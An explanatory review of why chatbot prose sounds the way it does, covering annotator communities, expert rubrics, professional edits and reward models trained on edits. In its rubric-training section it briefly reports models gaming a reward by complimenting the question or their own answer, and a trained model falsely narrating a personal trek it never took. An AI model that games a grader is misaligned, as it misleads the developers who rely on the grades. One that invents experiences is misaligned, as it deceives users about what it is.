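Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, used a natural experiment, a comparison created by outside events rather than by the researcher. In March 2024 Remotasks, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, as Gold reported for Computerworld. Meta released Llama 2 before the cutoff, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. If Nigerians helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, post-training should have pulled only the older model towards Nigerian English.

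Chooi put the questions from two standard chatbot tests to the base and assistant versions of both models and collected between 220,000 and 260,000 words from each. The human texts for comparison were about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and several million words of American English. Chooi counted every pair of neighbouring words, such as "it is", and calculated its share of all the pairs in each collection. The Jensen–Shannon distance then measures how much two collections differ:

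distance = √(½ Σ p × log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q / m))

Here p and q are a word pair's shares in the two collections, m is the average of p and q, and Σ means adding up the results for all word pairs. The distance is 0 if both collections use every pair equally often and 1 if they have no pairs in common.

For each model, Chooi calculated its distance from US English minus its distance from Nigerian English. A larger result means the model is closer to Nigerian English relative to US English.

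| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, assistant | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, assistant | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models had the same gap. Post-training widened it by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and narrowed it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Subtracting one change from the other cancels out anything that post-training does equally to both models, and gives a "difference in differences" of 0.0049.

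Post-training took both models further from both Nigerian and US English. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English, but its distance from Nigerian English just grew less (by 0.0033) than its distance from US English (by 0.0066).

These changes are also very small, at a few thousandths. The base and assistant versions of Llama 2 are 0.65 apart, although both answered the same questions. In samples of this size, many word pairs turn up in one text and not in another because they are rare. Chooi didn't test for statistical significance, and shifts this small could be chance.

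To see which word pairs contributed, Chooi scored each one:

score = (share in Nigerian texts − share in US texts) × (change in Llama 2 − change in Llama 3.1)

"Change" means the pair's share in the assistant's answers minus its share in the base model's. A pair scores highly if it is more common in the Nigerian texts and its change was higher in Llama 2, or if it is more common in the US texts and its change was higher in Llama 3.1. The top ten pairs on the Nigerian side included "it is" and "is not", while the top ten on the US side included "it's a" and "it's not".

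This pattern fits descriptions of Nigerian English as formal. Most Nigerians learn English at school and, according to research Chooi cites, treat formal English as a sign of education. But 87% of the students in one Nigerian survey used contractions in their writing. Chooi also argues that post-training doesn't simply make models more formal, because then both Llamas would have avoided contractions, and Llama 3.1 moved towards them. However, the score combines the changes in the two models, and Chooi gives no separate counts of contractions.

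### Does the closure explain the difference?

Nobody outside Meta and its suppliers knows whether Nigerians worked on Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, mentions outside vendors without naming them. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, and points out that Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. The purchase is weak evidence about who rated answers two years earlier. Meta declined to comment to AFP on its relationship with Scale AI.

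The release dates don't show when the annotators did their work, either. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its Llama 3 models in six rounds, and in each round it trained the reward model on suitable examples from all the preference data collected so far. Chooi left out the first Llama 3 release, which came only a month after the closure, but Llama 3.1, released three months later, may still have relied partly on comparisons made before the closure.

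Meta also changed its methods between the two models. For Llama 2, annotators wrote many of the example answers, and Meta collected 27,540 examples in this way. For Llama 3, models wrote most of the examples. A model typically produced 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picked the best. In later rounds, Meta added instructions about tone and style. It also removed or edited examples to cut down on emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. Any of these steps could have made Llama 3.1 less stiff, whoever the raters were.

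Even Llama 2's formality may come from how Meta chose its annotators rather than from where they lived. Meta tested them on grammar and writing style before hiring them, which may have favoured people who write formally in any country.

Another problem is that the human texts differ in genre as well as country. Besides contractions, the US list contains "I was", "and then" and "do you", which are common in stories and dialogue, while the Nigerian list contains "such as", "should be" and "by the", which suit explanatory prose. Even the base models were closer to the Nigerian texts, although they were trained mostly on American English. This is easier to explain if the Nigerian collection contains more of the kind of prose that models write. Chooi acknowledges the problem but found no better-matched collections.

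Chooi suggests repeating the comparison with New Zealand English, since few New Zealanders are likely to have worked as annotators. If Llama 2 had shifted towards that variety too, Nigerian annotators could hardly be the reason. A cleaner experiment would start with one base model and one set of example answers, then train separate copies on the choices of raters from different countries.

### "Delve" in the Llama models

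If Nigerian annotators were the source of "delve", the word should be rarer in the model trained without them. In samples of similar size, Chooi found 7 word pairs containing a form of "delve" in the Llama 2 assistant's answers and 12 in Llama 3.1's. Each use normally belongs to two pairs ("to delve" and "delve into"), so Llama 2 used the word about four times and Llama 3.1 about six. Compared with its own base model, Llama 2 had the larger increase proportionally, from 1 pair to 7, while Llama 3.1 went from 2 to 12. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from such small numbers.

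The human texts add little evidence. "Delve" was about four times as common in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones, but the Nigerian figure of roughly 6 uses per million words rests on five word pairs, or two or three uses. GPT-3.5 used the four forms of "delve" 218 times per million words in its scientific abstracts, about 35 times as often. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because phrases like "this study delves into" are natural in abstracts. Still, a model that merely copied Nigerian writers would be unlikely to use the word this much. Hern's hypothesis probably requires that raters liked the word and that training amplified their preference.

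Other features of Nigerian and Kenyan English are largely missing from ChatGPT's prose. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and looked for ten distinctive features of each variety in the replies. For American English, the replies contained 78% as many of these features as the messages did. The figure was 72% for British English, but only 13% for Nigerian English and 10% for Kenyan English. GPT-3.5 never introduced a Nigerian or Kenyan feature that wasn't in the message. It also used American spelling more than the writers did, even in reply to British messages.

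This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT absorbed a whole dialect from its annotators. They could still have influenced how formal its prose is, because the features came mostly from everyday grammar, such as the missing article in "all I wish you is happy stay". Annotators who write formal answers for a client would probably avoid such features.

### Writers who are taken for chatbots

Whatever the cause, readers now mistake some African writers' prose for a machine's. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang describes working for days on a proposal, then being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang agrees that the two styles share features such as balanced sentences, linking phrases and groups of three, but says that Kenyans learned to write this way at school.

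For Olang's generation, a 40-minute English composition in the national primary school exam could decide which secondary school a child went to. Pupils memorised lists of impressive words and wrote that a character "strode purposefully" rather than "walked". They opened with a proverb and returned to it at the end. Olang traces this style to the formal English of British colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters, which remained a mark of education after independence.

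Olang attributes the resemblance to training text rather than to annotators. On this account, models learned from books, academic papers and legal documents, which belong to the same formal tradition as the Kenyan classroom. A chatbot could then resemble Kenyan or Nigerian prose without any Kenyan or Nigerian having trained it. This can't be the full explanation, because base models also learn informal registers, so something in post-training must favour the formal one. Raters from any country who associate formality with competence could have that effect.

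In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, published in Flaming Hydra, a Nigerian writer guesses that the American magazine taught Nigerians to say "delve" where others say "dive". The writer recalls how widely people read it in Nigeria.

Readers' suspicion can have serious consequences. In 2026 "The Serpent in the Grove", a story by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes the fierce debate over whether Nazir had written it. The allegation is disputed, so the case isn't an established example of a person's own writing being mistaken for a chatbot's.

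AI-text detectors could make such mistakes more common. Olang argues that they penalise predictable wording and sentences of similar length, both of which Kenyan schools encouraged. Chooi cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues that found detectors biased against non-native writers of English, and warns that people in countries with many annotators may be especially at risk. Chooi didn't test detectors on Nigerian or Kenyan prose, so the size of that risk is unknown.

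### Formality and the origin of "delve"

Annotators plausibly made some chatbots more formal. People who learned at school to value formal English could pass on that preference when they write or rate answers. Chooi's result on contractions is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence. The origin of "delve" is unproved. Nobody has shown that Nigerian annotators used the word in their example answers or chose answers containing it more often than other raters did.

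Newer models may not help settle the question. Okeke (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out*, reports that the most valuable annotation platforms now exclude Nigerians. But a habit annotators introduced could outlast their work, because developers train new models on older models' answers.

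## What do experts correct in chatbot prose?

Developers hire subject-matter experts mainly to make answers more accurate and complete, and the published rubrics contain few criteria about prose. When professional writers edit chatbot text, they most often change awkward wording, poor sentence structure, needless explanation and clichés. The writers prefer the edited text, but it probably keeps much of the chatbot's recognisable style, which a model trained on it could then learn.

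### The work experts do

An expert may write example answers, compare answers, correct a model's errors or write rubrics. AI companies seldom publish the resulting training data, but they do publish benchmarks, or tests of what models can do, which give some idea of what companies ask experts for.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for which OpenAI hired professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request and a finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled work by people and models, taking more than an hour per comparison on average.

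The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. A grader could object to either fault without disliking the prose. Graders often considered structure and style too, but choosing between two products doesn't separate style from content. Style may also have revealed who did the work, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person.

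In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time on which piece of work was better, compared with about 73% for the generalist contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT. GDPval's tasks were much longer and harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that hiring experts makes comparisons more consistent.

### The contents of rubrics

Once experts have written a rubric, an automatic judge can apply it to any number of answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, a health-care benchmark, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 tasks. That count comes from Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, who built a similar benchmark for law and finance with 182 professionals and 19,356 criteria. Their experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults. The score of an answer is:

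score = total weight of the criteria it meets / total of all positive weights

The guidelines give essential content a weight of 8 to 10, and optional details that improve clarity or precision a weight of 1 to 3. If the positive weights add up to 100, an answer loses 0.1 for omitting a formula weighted 10, and 0.02 for omitting a clarifying detail weighted 2.

The criteria fall into 11 categories, such as legal accuracy, practical utility and the handling of uncertainty, but none is for prose style. The closest is instruction following, which includes suiting the answer to a lawyer or a layperson. Style is left out partly because every criterion has to be either true or false of an answer, and most readers should agree which. They could agree on whether an answer "states the filing deadline", but probably not on whether it "reads like a letter from a solicitor". Akyürek and colleagues consider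 it an advantage that rubrics are neutral about style.

In one of their sample conversations, a model begins its reply to a question about bank liquidity by calling it "an excellent and highly relevant question". The criteria with the highest weight require a definition of the liquidity ratio, a clear point of failure, numerical warning signs and a list of steps, so an answer could open with the same compliment and still earn all of those points.

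The clearest count comes from *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA that covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Of the experts' criteria, 62.9% concern reasoning, 34.1% finding the right information and 3.0% style. Even the style criteria are mostly about formatting and clarity, such as rounding share prices to two decimal places. The count may understate how much style matters to these experts, because one style criterion can apply to a whole report while a factual one covers a single point. Experts can also specify style in the task itself. One finance task was to write an investment memo mostly in text, without too many tables and bullet points, which is the opposite of a typical chatbot layout.

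These rubrics come from published benchmarks, and companies may use different ones in training. If the training rubrics are similar, they will reward correct content and do little to improve or worsen the prose.

### Fatigue and other practical limits

Each ProfBench expert spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, which included writing the prompt and 15 to 60 criteria, and grading three models' answers. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even experts can find it hard to write criteria for their own field.

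*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a 12-week study of one team building a chatbot to advise university teachers. The lead author joined the team and observed its meetings, messages and sessions with experts, who were teaching consultants at the same university. The consultants supplied example conversations for training and helped write the evaluation criteria.

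The consultants grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some struggled to design criteria because they knew little about how language models work. They also worried about giving their professional knowledge away as training data. They took part largely because they trusted the institution and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. Freelancers on annotation platforms may not have these motives.

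When the team ran short of expert conversations, it used data augmentation, which means making extra examples from existing ones. This is common, but if a language model writes the extra examples, its style can get into data that was supposed to come from experts. One small team's experience can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

### How 18 writers edited chatbot prose

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) provide the most detailed evidence on style. For their paper *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, they hired professional writers to edit chatbot prose line by line and name the fault behind every change.

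To get realistic assignments, the researchers took paragraphs from published work. About three-quarters were fiction from *The New Yorker*, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice columns. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a question that could have prompted it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each answered about a third of the questions, in paragraphs averaging 205 words. The researchers instructed the models to be original and to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

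Eight writers first edited 200 of these paragraphs and described the faults in their own words. Many of their 50 labels overlapped. One writer's "Show don't tell", for example, meant much the same as another's "Unnecessary because implied". The researchers merged the labels into seven faults and kept only those that at least four writers had identified.

In the main study, 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, or between seven and eight per paragraph on average. All the writers had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts, the usual American degree in creative writing.

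| Fault | What the writers objected to | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Inexact or ill-fitting words, such as "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Telling readers what they already know or can work out | 18% |
| Cliché | Phrases and images that have lost their force through overuse | 17% |
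| Purple prose | Ornate language that conveys little | – |
| Lack of specificity and detail | General statements where the text needs particulars | – |
| Tense inconsistency | Accidental shifts between past and present | – |

The last three faults account for the remaining 17% between them.

The following invented example shows several of these edits at once. This is the draft:

> Elena stood in her father's kitchen, the silence hanging in the air like a heavy fog. A mix of grief and relief washed over her as she looked at his empty chair. He was gone, and nothing would ever be the same.

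And this is the edited version:

> Elena stood in her father's kitchen. His reading glasses were on the chair, where somebody would sit on them. She put them in her pocket.

The editor cuts the fog because it is a cliché. She or he replaces "a mix of grief and relief" with the glasses, because the phrase names two emotions but gives no detail particular to Elena or her father. The editor also cuts the last sentence, because the reader already knows from the empty chair that her father is dead.

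Most real edits were smaller. Replacements made up 74%, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. An edit had to remove or add at least 40 characters to count as a deletion or insertion. By an automatic measure of similarity, about 70% of the replacements and insertions kept the original meaning and the other 30% changed it, so even editing for style often affects content. For example, fixing a vague sentence usually means inventing a detail.

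The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, though GPT-4o wrote slightly more purple prose and Llama slightly more needless exposition. After editing each paragraph, the writers scored the original and their own version out of 10, without knowing which model had written the original. After adjustment for each writer's strictness, the unedited paragraphs averaged about 5 for non-fiction and 4.5 for fiction, with no significant difference between models. All three models also repeated some of the same phrases. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of their paragraphs, and "a sense of" and "the weight of" were far more common than in the published originals. The researchers suggest that the models may have shared fine-tuning data or learned from one another's output.

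Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original draft, a version edited by another writer, and a version edited by the model using examples of the writers' edits. Three writers ranked each set without knowing how the versions differed.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.5 |
| Edited by the model | 2.0 |
| Unedited draft | 2.5 |

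The writers' versions ranked first 65% of the time. The models did no better when the researchers told them which passages a writer had marked, so the models had more trouble fixing faults than finding them.

This is good evidence that editing improves the prose by these writers' standards. But the judges had worked on the same project with the same list of faults, so they may have shared tastes that other readers don't have. The published paragraphs weren't among the versions they ranked, so the test didn't measure how close the edited text came to professional writing. The results also cover only short literary passages, not legal letters or clinical notes.

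### How far experts agree

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about 6. The average overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57, where 1 would mean that everything one writer marked lay within the other's selections. The overlap fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault. In one paragraph, all three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it needless exposition. One writer shortened it to "The numbers stared back", one replaced it with a new image, and one deleted it.

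Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, found a similar pattern with "slop", a broader notion of bad writing. The word is popularly used for low-quality text that seems to come from a machine. The researchers first asked 19 people with backgrounds such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define it, and they complained about content as well as style. The most common complaint was irrelevance, from nine people, followed by factual errors and repetition, with seven each.

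Three professional copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. Some of the news articles were by human journalists. The overlap between pairs of editors was 0.64 to 0.80, but they hardly agreed at all on whether a text as a whole was slop. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

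The editors called 36% of the texts slop on average. Two people who each applied the label to 36% of texts at random would agree on about 54% of them (0.36² + 0.64²), which gives a kappa of 0. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, and the highest of these corresponds to agreement on about 59% of the texts.

These numbers probably overstate the contrast. The overlap scores aren't corrected for chance, and two editors who each mark most of a paragraph will overlap whatever they think of it. The editors also gave their overall verdict before they looked for individual faults. Still, the more faults they marked in a text, the more likely they were to have called it slop, so the verdicts weren't arbitrary. The verdict depended on tone, coherence, relevance, density and bias in news articles, and on factual errors and structure in short answers.

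For training, this suggests that marked passages are more useful than overall grades. In a related argument about preference learning, Chakrabarty and colleagues say that a rater's choice between two separate answers reveals little about any one fault, because the answers differ in dozens of ways and may both be bad. A draft and its edited version differ only where the editor saw a problem. Meta used edited answers in its preference data for Llama 3.1 partly for this reason.

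Automatic judges can't yet do this work. GPT-5, given the same guide as the copy-editors, called only 8% of texts slop, and its verdicts agreed with theirs no better than chance. That comparison is a little unfair, since the editors barely agreed with one another about which texts were slop. But they did agree about which passages to mark, and GPT-5 marked different ones.

### What editing leaves behind

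Improving a draft doesn't necessarily remove its style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* with 81 members of the public. The participants did writing tasks in which a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. For two tasks, they wrote alone. For four others, they listed the details they wanted to include, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves.

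The researchers measured style using a model trained to recognise authors. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts by the same person get similar embeddings even when their subjects differ. The table shows the size of each effect in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's own writing, after editing compared with before | +0.55 |
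| Similarity to model text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the person's own writing, compared with its similarity to model text | −1.43 |

When people edited the text, it moved towards their own style more than towards other people's, but it was still much closer to a chatbot's writing than to their own. Different people's edited texts also resembled one another more than their unassisted texts did.

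The participants didn't notice this, and rated their edited drafts as no less typical of their style than the texts they had written alone. They had removed em dashes and words such as "dive", added contractions, and changed "assistance" to "help". One replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". Others added clichés of their own. These edits changed words and punctuation, which are much easier to notice than grammar and rhythm.

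The size of the gap is uncertain. Baumler and colleagues had only two unassisted texts from each person, written for different tasks from the edited ones. They acknowledge that this may make the edited drafts look less personal than they were. The embeddings may also reflect features that readers don't care about.

Professionals would probably remove more. The participants had to spend at least two minutes on each draft, while Chakrabarty's writers took about seven minutes per paragraph. Yet the writers also kept many of the constructions that the models overuse. They changed 54% of phrases built like "a mix of fear and..." and only 27% of those built like "the weight of past grievances", though both patterns were rarer in the published paragraphs. Some of the phrases they kept may have been good in context, but an editor who sees one paragraph at a time has no reason to correct a pattern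 that is harmless in each paragraph and far too common overall.

Experts may also react to grammar without being able to point to it. Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the copy-editors' verdicts from measurable features of the text. Features of sentence structure alone predicted the verdicts better than vocabulary or the usual measures of text quality, but were still only moderately accurate. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to identify features of syntax consciously. Chakrabarty's list of seven faults doesn't include the "-ing" clauses or nominalisations that linguists count in chatbot prose.

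Edited drafts may pass on much of the original style when developers use them as training data, because supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the words that the editor left alone along with the corrections. In preference learning with DPO, if the edited version is the preferred answer and the draft the rejected one, everything before the first edit is identical in both and cancels out of the formula. Later unchanged passages nearly cancel too. Training then pushes the model away from the faults that editors marked, but does little about habits they didn't notice. Answers that experts write from scratch avoid both problems but cost more. Chakrabarty's team has since used edits to train models that score writing.

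### Is the prose good but too familiar?

One defence of chatbot prose is that its only fault is that readers have seen too much of it. On this view, a sentence that readers now recognise as a chatbot's would have seemed elegant in 2021, and experts object to it because they are tired of the style.

The defence is partly right. A cliché is a fault only because of overuse, and "unspoken" is an ordinary word that becomes irritating after a dozen paragraphs. Some of Chakrabarty's writers edited more than 100 paragraphs and may have grown tired of the models' habits. The "not X but Y" pattern also has a respectable history. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, traces it to epanorthosis, a figure of classical rhetoric in which speakers correct themselves to make a stronger claim. But the study that Dolan reports found early signs that models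 overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others. This mismatch with the register would be a fault even to readers who had never seen chatbot prose.

Other faults are also a problem the first time a reader meets them. Run-on sentences and paragraphs that change tense halfway are hard to follow, and needless exposition wastes the reader's time. Chakrabarty's writers cut about as much exposition from the paragraphs they rated highly as from those they rated poorly, whereas clichés and awkward wording became rarer as the scores rose. Sentence structure and exposition together made up 38% of the edits.

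*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that leading models tend to write prose that is hard to read. This is unexpected if the prose is overfamiliar, because people process familiar wording quickly. Compared with paraphrases, the models' text contains more rare word sequences, more verbs made from nouns, more inanimate subjects and more clauses that leave out "that" or "which", as in "the plan the committee chose". Earlier research linked these features to slower or harder reading. The effect was smaller in essays and varied between models, so it isn't a fixed property of chatbot prose.

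Newer models further complicate the defence because developers have already removed some of the most familiar habits. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares recent models with human writers and finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers. But it uses negative descriptions (saying what something is not) 12 times as often as people do, and Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often. These figures come from a marketing firm's own research, so they need some caution. If they are roughly right, a reader with no earlier exposure to chatbots could tire of these patterns within a few pages of a single model's prose.

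None of these studies fully separates familiarity from quality. To do that, researchers could give the same drafts and edited versions to experts who use chatbots every day and to equally qualified experts who almost never read chatbot output. If only the first group preferred the edited versions, familiarity would be the better explanation.

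## Does training on experts' edits and grades change the style?

A program trained on experts' edits can pick better versions of a chatbot's draft, and professional writers usually agree with its choices. But this improves a text after the model has written it and doesn't change the model's default style. Training against rubrics does change how a model writes, but in the few cases with published counts or samples, some old habits remain and new ones appear.

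### What an edit adds to a choice

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) points out that a choice between two drafts reveals little about any one fault, and that raters usually can't reject both. An edit, by contrast, marks the faulty words and supplies better ones.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train a model on the same edit. The first uses the edited text as an example for supervised fine-tuning. The second uses the draft and the edited text as a preference pair. The third uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the edited text. A model can learn to predict this number and then to reduce it through reinforcement learning. The distance is about 1 for changing "a silent kitchen" to "a quiet kitchen" and may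 be 100 for rewriting a paragraph.

Each method has a weakness. Fine-tuning also teaches the assistant the faults the editor left in. Training on preference pairs treats the edited text as better than the draft, but the pairs don't show how much better it is. The size of the edit gives a measure of this, but it gives more weight to cutting a long cliché than to correcting a misplaced "not". Misra and colleagues got the best results by training a separate model with each method, then using further edits to find out which model's text needed the least correction. Their editors were simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods would work with professional writers.

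### Can models recognise good prose?

Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to use edits to teach a model to recognise good writing. To test whether this worked, they combined five sets of paired texts into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 judgements on about 3,300 different pairs, as most pairs appear twice, once in each order. Experts ranked the texts in two of the sets. In two others, the researchers assumed that a published author's text was better than an imitation. The last set consists of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often each of four systems picked the better text, as a percentage.

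| Set | Texts compared | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram detector | Reward model trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published fiction and models' imitations | 7.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and models' stories | 56.2 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 |
| LAMP | Models' drafts and edited versions | 37.8 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Style Mimic | Well-known authors and students imitating them | 47.7 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
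| LM Arena | Two models' answers | 55.4 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Average | | 40.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 74.3 |

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51.7% and 46.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Skywork, a reward model that scored 93% on a general test of reward models, got 60.5%.

An average near 50% can hide a strong preference. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the machine's imitation over the published author's text 92.5% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a language model prefers its own version of a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and criticises the original as too literal.

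Some later systems do much better on a similar task. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for accuracy and length. Standard models chose the text that people preferred 52.7% of the time, but models that write out their reasoning before deciding averaged 81.8%.

### A reward model trained on edits

The training data came from the team's earlier project, in which professional writers edited chatbot paragraphs and scored each one before and after. Chakrabarty and colleagues turned 1,000 of these pairs into 4,000 training examples. Half trained the reward models to pick the better of the two versions, given in either order. The other half trained them to predict the writer's score out of 10 for a single version. The best reward model was built on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It beat versions built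 on the far larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The edit-trained model's average of 74.3% includes the Synthetic Mirror set, where Pangram got every pair right just by detecting machine text. A system can therefore score almost perfectly on that set without being able to judge quality. Without that set, the edit-trained model averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and Pangram 56.2%. The LAMP result is better evidence, because a model wrote the first draft of every text in that set, but those pairs came from the same project as the training data.

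The edit-trained model predicted Arena votes no better than chance. The votes may be noisy, since no system reached 60% accuracy, or the public may have different preferences from the writers. Either way, rewarding an assistant for meeting these writers' standards wouldn't necessarily win it more votes.

The model's scores reflect small improvements. When the researchers applied a writer's edits to a draft one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model had been trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs.

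### Editing and choosing

Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the same edits to imitate the writers' editing in three steps: list the faulty passages and name each fault, write a replacement for each passage, and put the replacements into the text. They used the fine-tuned models to generate 20 edited versions of each new draft, scored them with the reward model, and discarded any that scored below the draft.

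The experiment used 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Nine professional writers ranked the versions, with three writers ranking each set. The paper doesn't state whether the writers knew how the versions differed.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited version with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Edited version picked at random | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

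Most of the gain came from choosing among the edits. A randomly picked edit ranked only slightly above the draft, even though it had scored at least as well. Across all pairs, the reward model matched the writers' preference 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed with the model 80% of the time when the scores of two versions differed by more than 3 points, but only 55% of the time when they differed by half a point or less.

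One draft, about a novelist whose father has died, ends by comparing the father's faith to "a compass". The randomly picked edit keeps this comparison. The highest-scoring edit cuts it and is much shorter, but still has the kind of "-ing" phrases that chatbots overuse, such as "eyes softening as he turned the pages". The reward model gave the draft 3.3, the randomly picked edit 4.4 and the highest-scoring edit 6.8.

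The experiment shows that 20 rewrites and a round of scoring can improve an existing draft. It doesn't show a change in an assistant's default style, because the researchers didn't use the reward to train a general assistant. They also didn't count chatbot habits before and after editing, and they describe the edited text as still far from expert quality.

Differences in content account for part of the remaining gap. The researchers retrained the reward model with 180 extra paragraphs by published writers and used it to score passages that models wrote from short or detailed prompts. With about 30 words of instruction, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With about 180 words on what the passage should contain, the best models reached about 7.0. Writing students who worked from the same details had a median of 8.6, so more detailed prompts helped the models but didn't close the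 gap. No readers checked these scores, and the retrained model had learned to give award-winning authors' writing a 10.

### Training against rubrics

A developer has to use the score during training to change the default style. One way is reinforcement learning against a rubric, but the rubric has to cover style. The template in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats style as optional, below essential facts and important reasoning.

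Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on style in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They collected over 10,000 rubrics, some written by people, some by language models and some by both. For creativity and empathy, experts first defined what to assess. Under one rubric, "Plain Narrative", answers should have short, plain sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and any hint of artificiality counts as a serious failure. Language models scored the answers on each criterion.

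The researchers also vetoed any reward for an answer that opens by praising the question or comments on its own quality. They based this veto on answers that had scored suspiciously high in early training runs, so the model had probably learned to earn points with compliments.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on just over 5,000 examples. It improved on writing tests but got worse on some others.

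| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.8 | 59.4 |

Training only on creativity and empathy caused larger losses, lowering the model's IFEval score by 5.9 points. The researchers therefore taught the model to follow instructions first and to write creatively afterwards.

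Huang and colleagues say that the trained model sounds plainer and much less "AI-like", but they give no counts of stylistic features, and their samples are hardly plain. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it had no such experiences. The version trained for plain narrative described a solo trek in the Swiss Alps, using familiar chatbot phrasing: its body was "a symphony of ache", each step was "a testament to the fragile, glorious act of living", and the mountain was "not a challenge to conquer, but a companion". This answer is also less honest than the original model's, because the model never had the experience it describes.

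*Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts from a test of instruction following, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. Training a small Qwen model on most of these prompts raised its average score on the rest from 0.756 to 0.795 and shortened its answers by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. So training on grades can reduce a chatbot's tendency to write at length. The gain in score is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same held-out prompts to choose the best version of the model and to measure its score.

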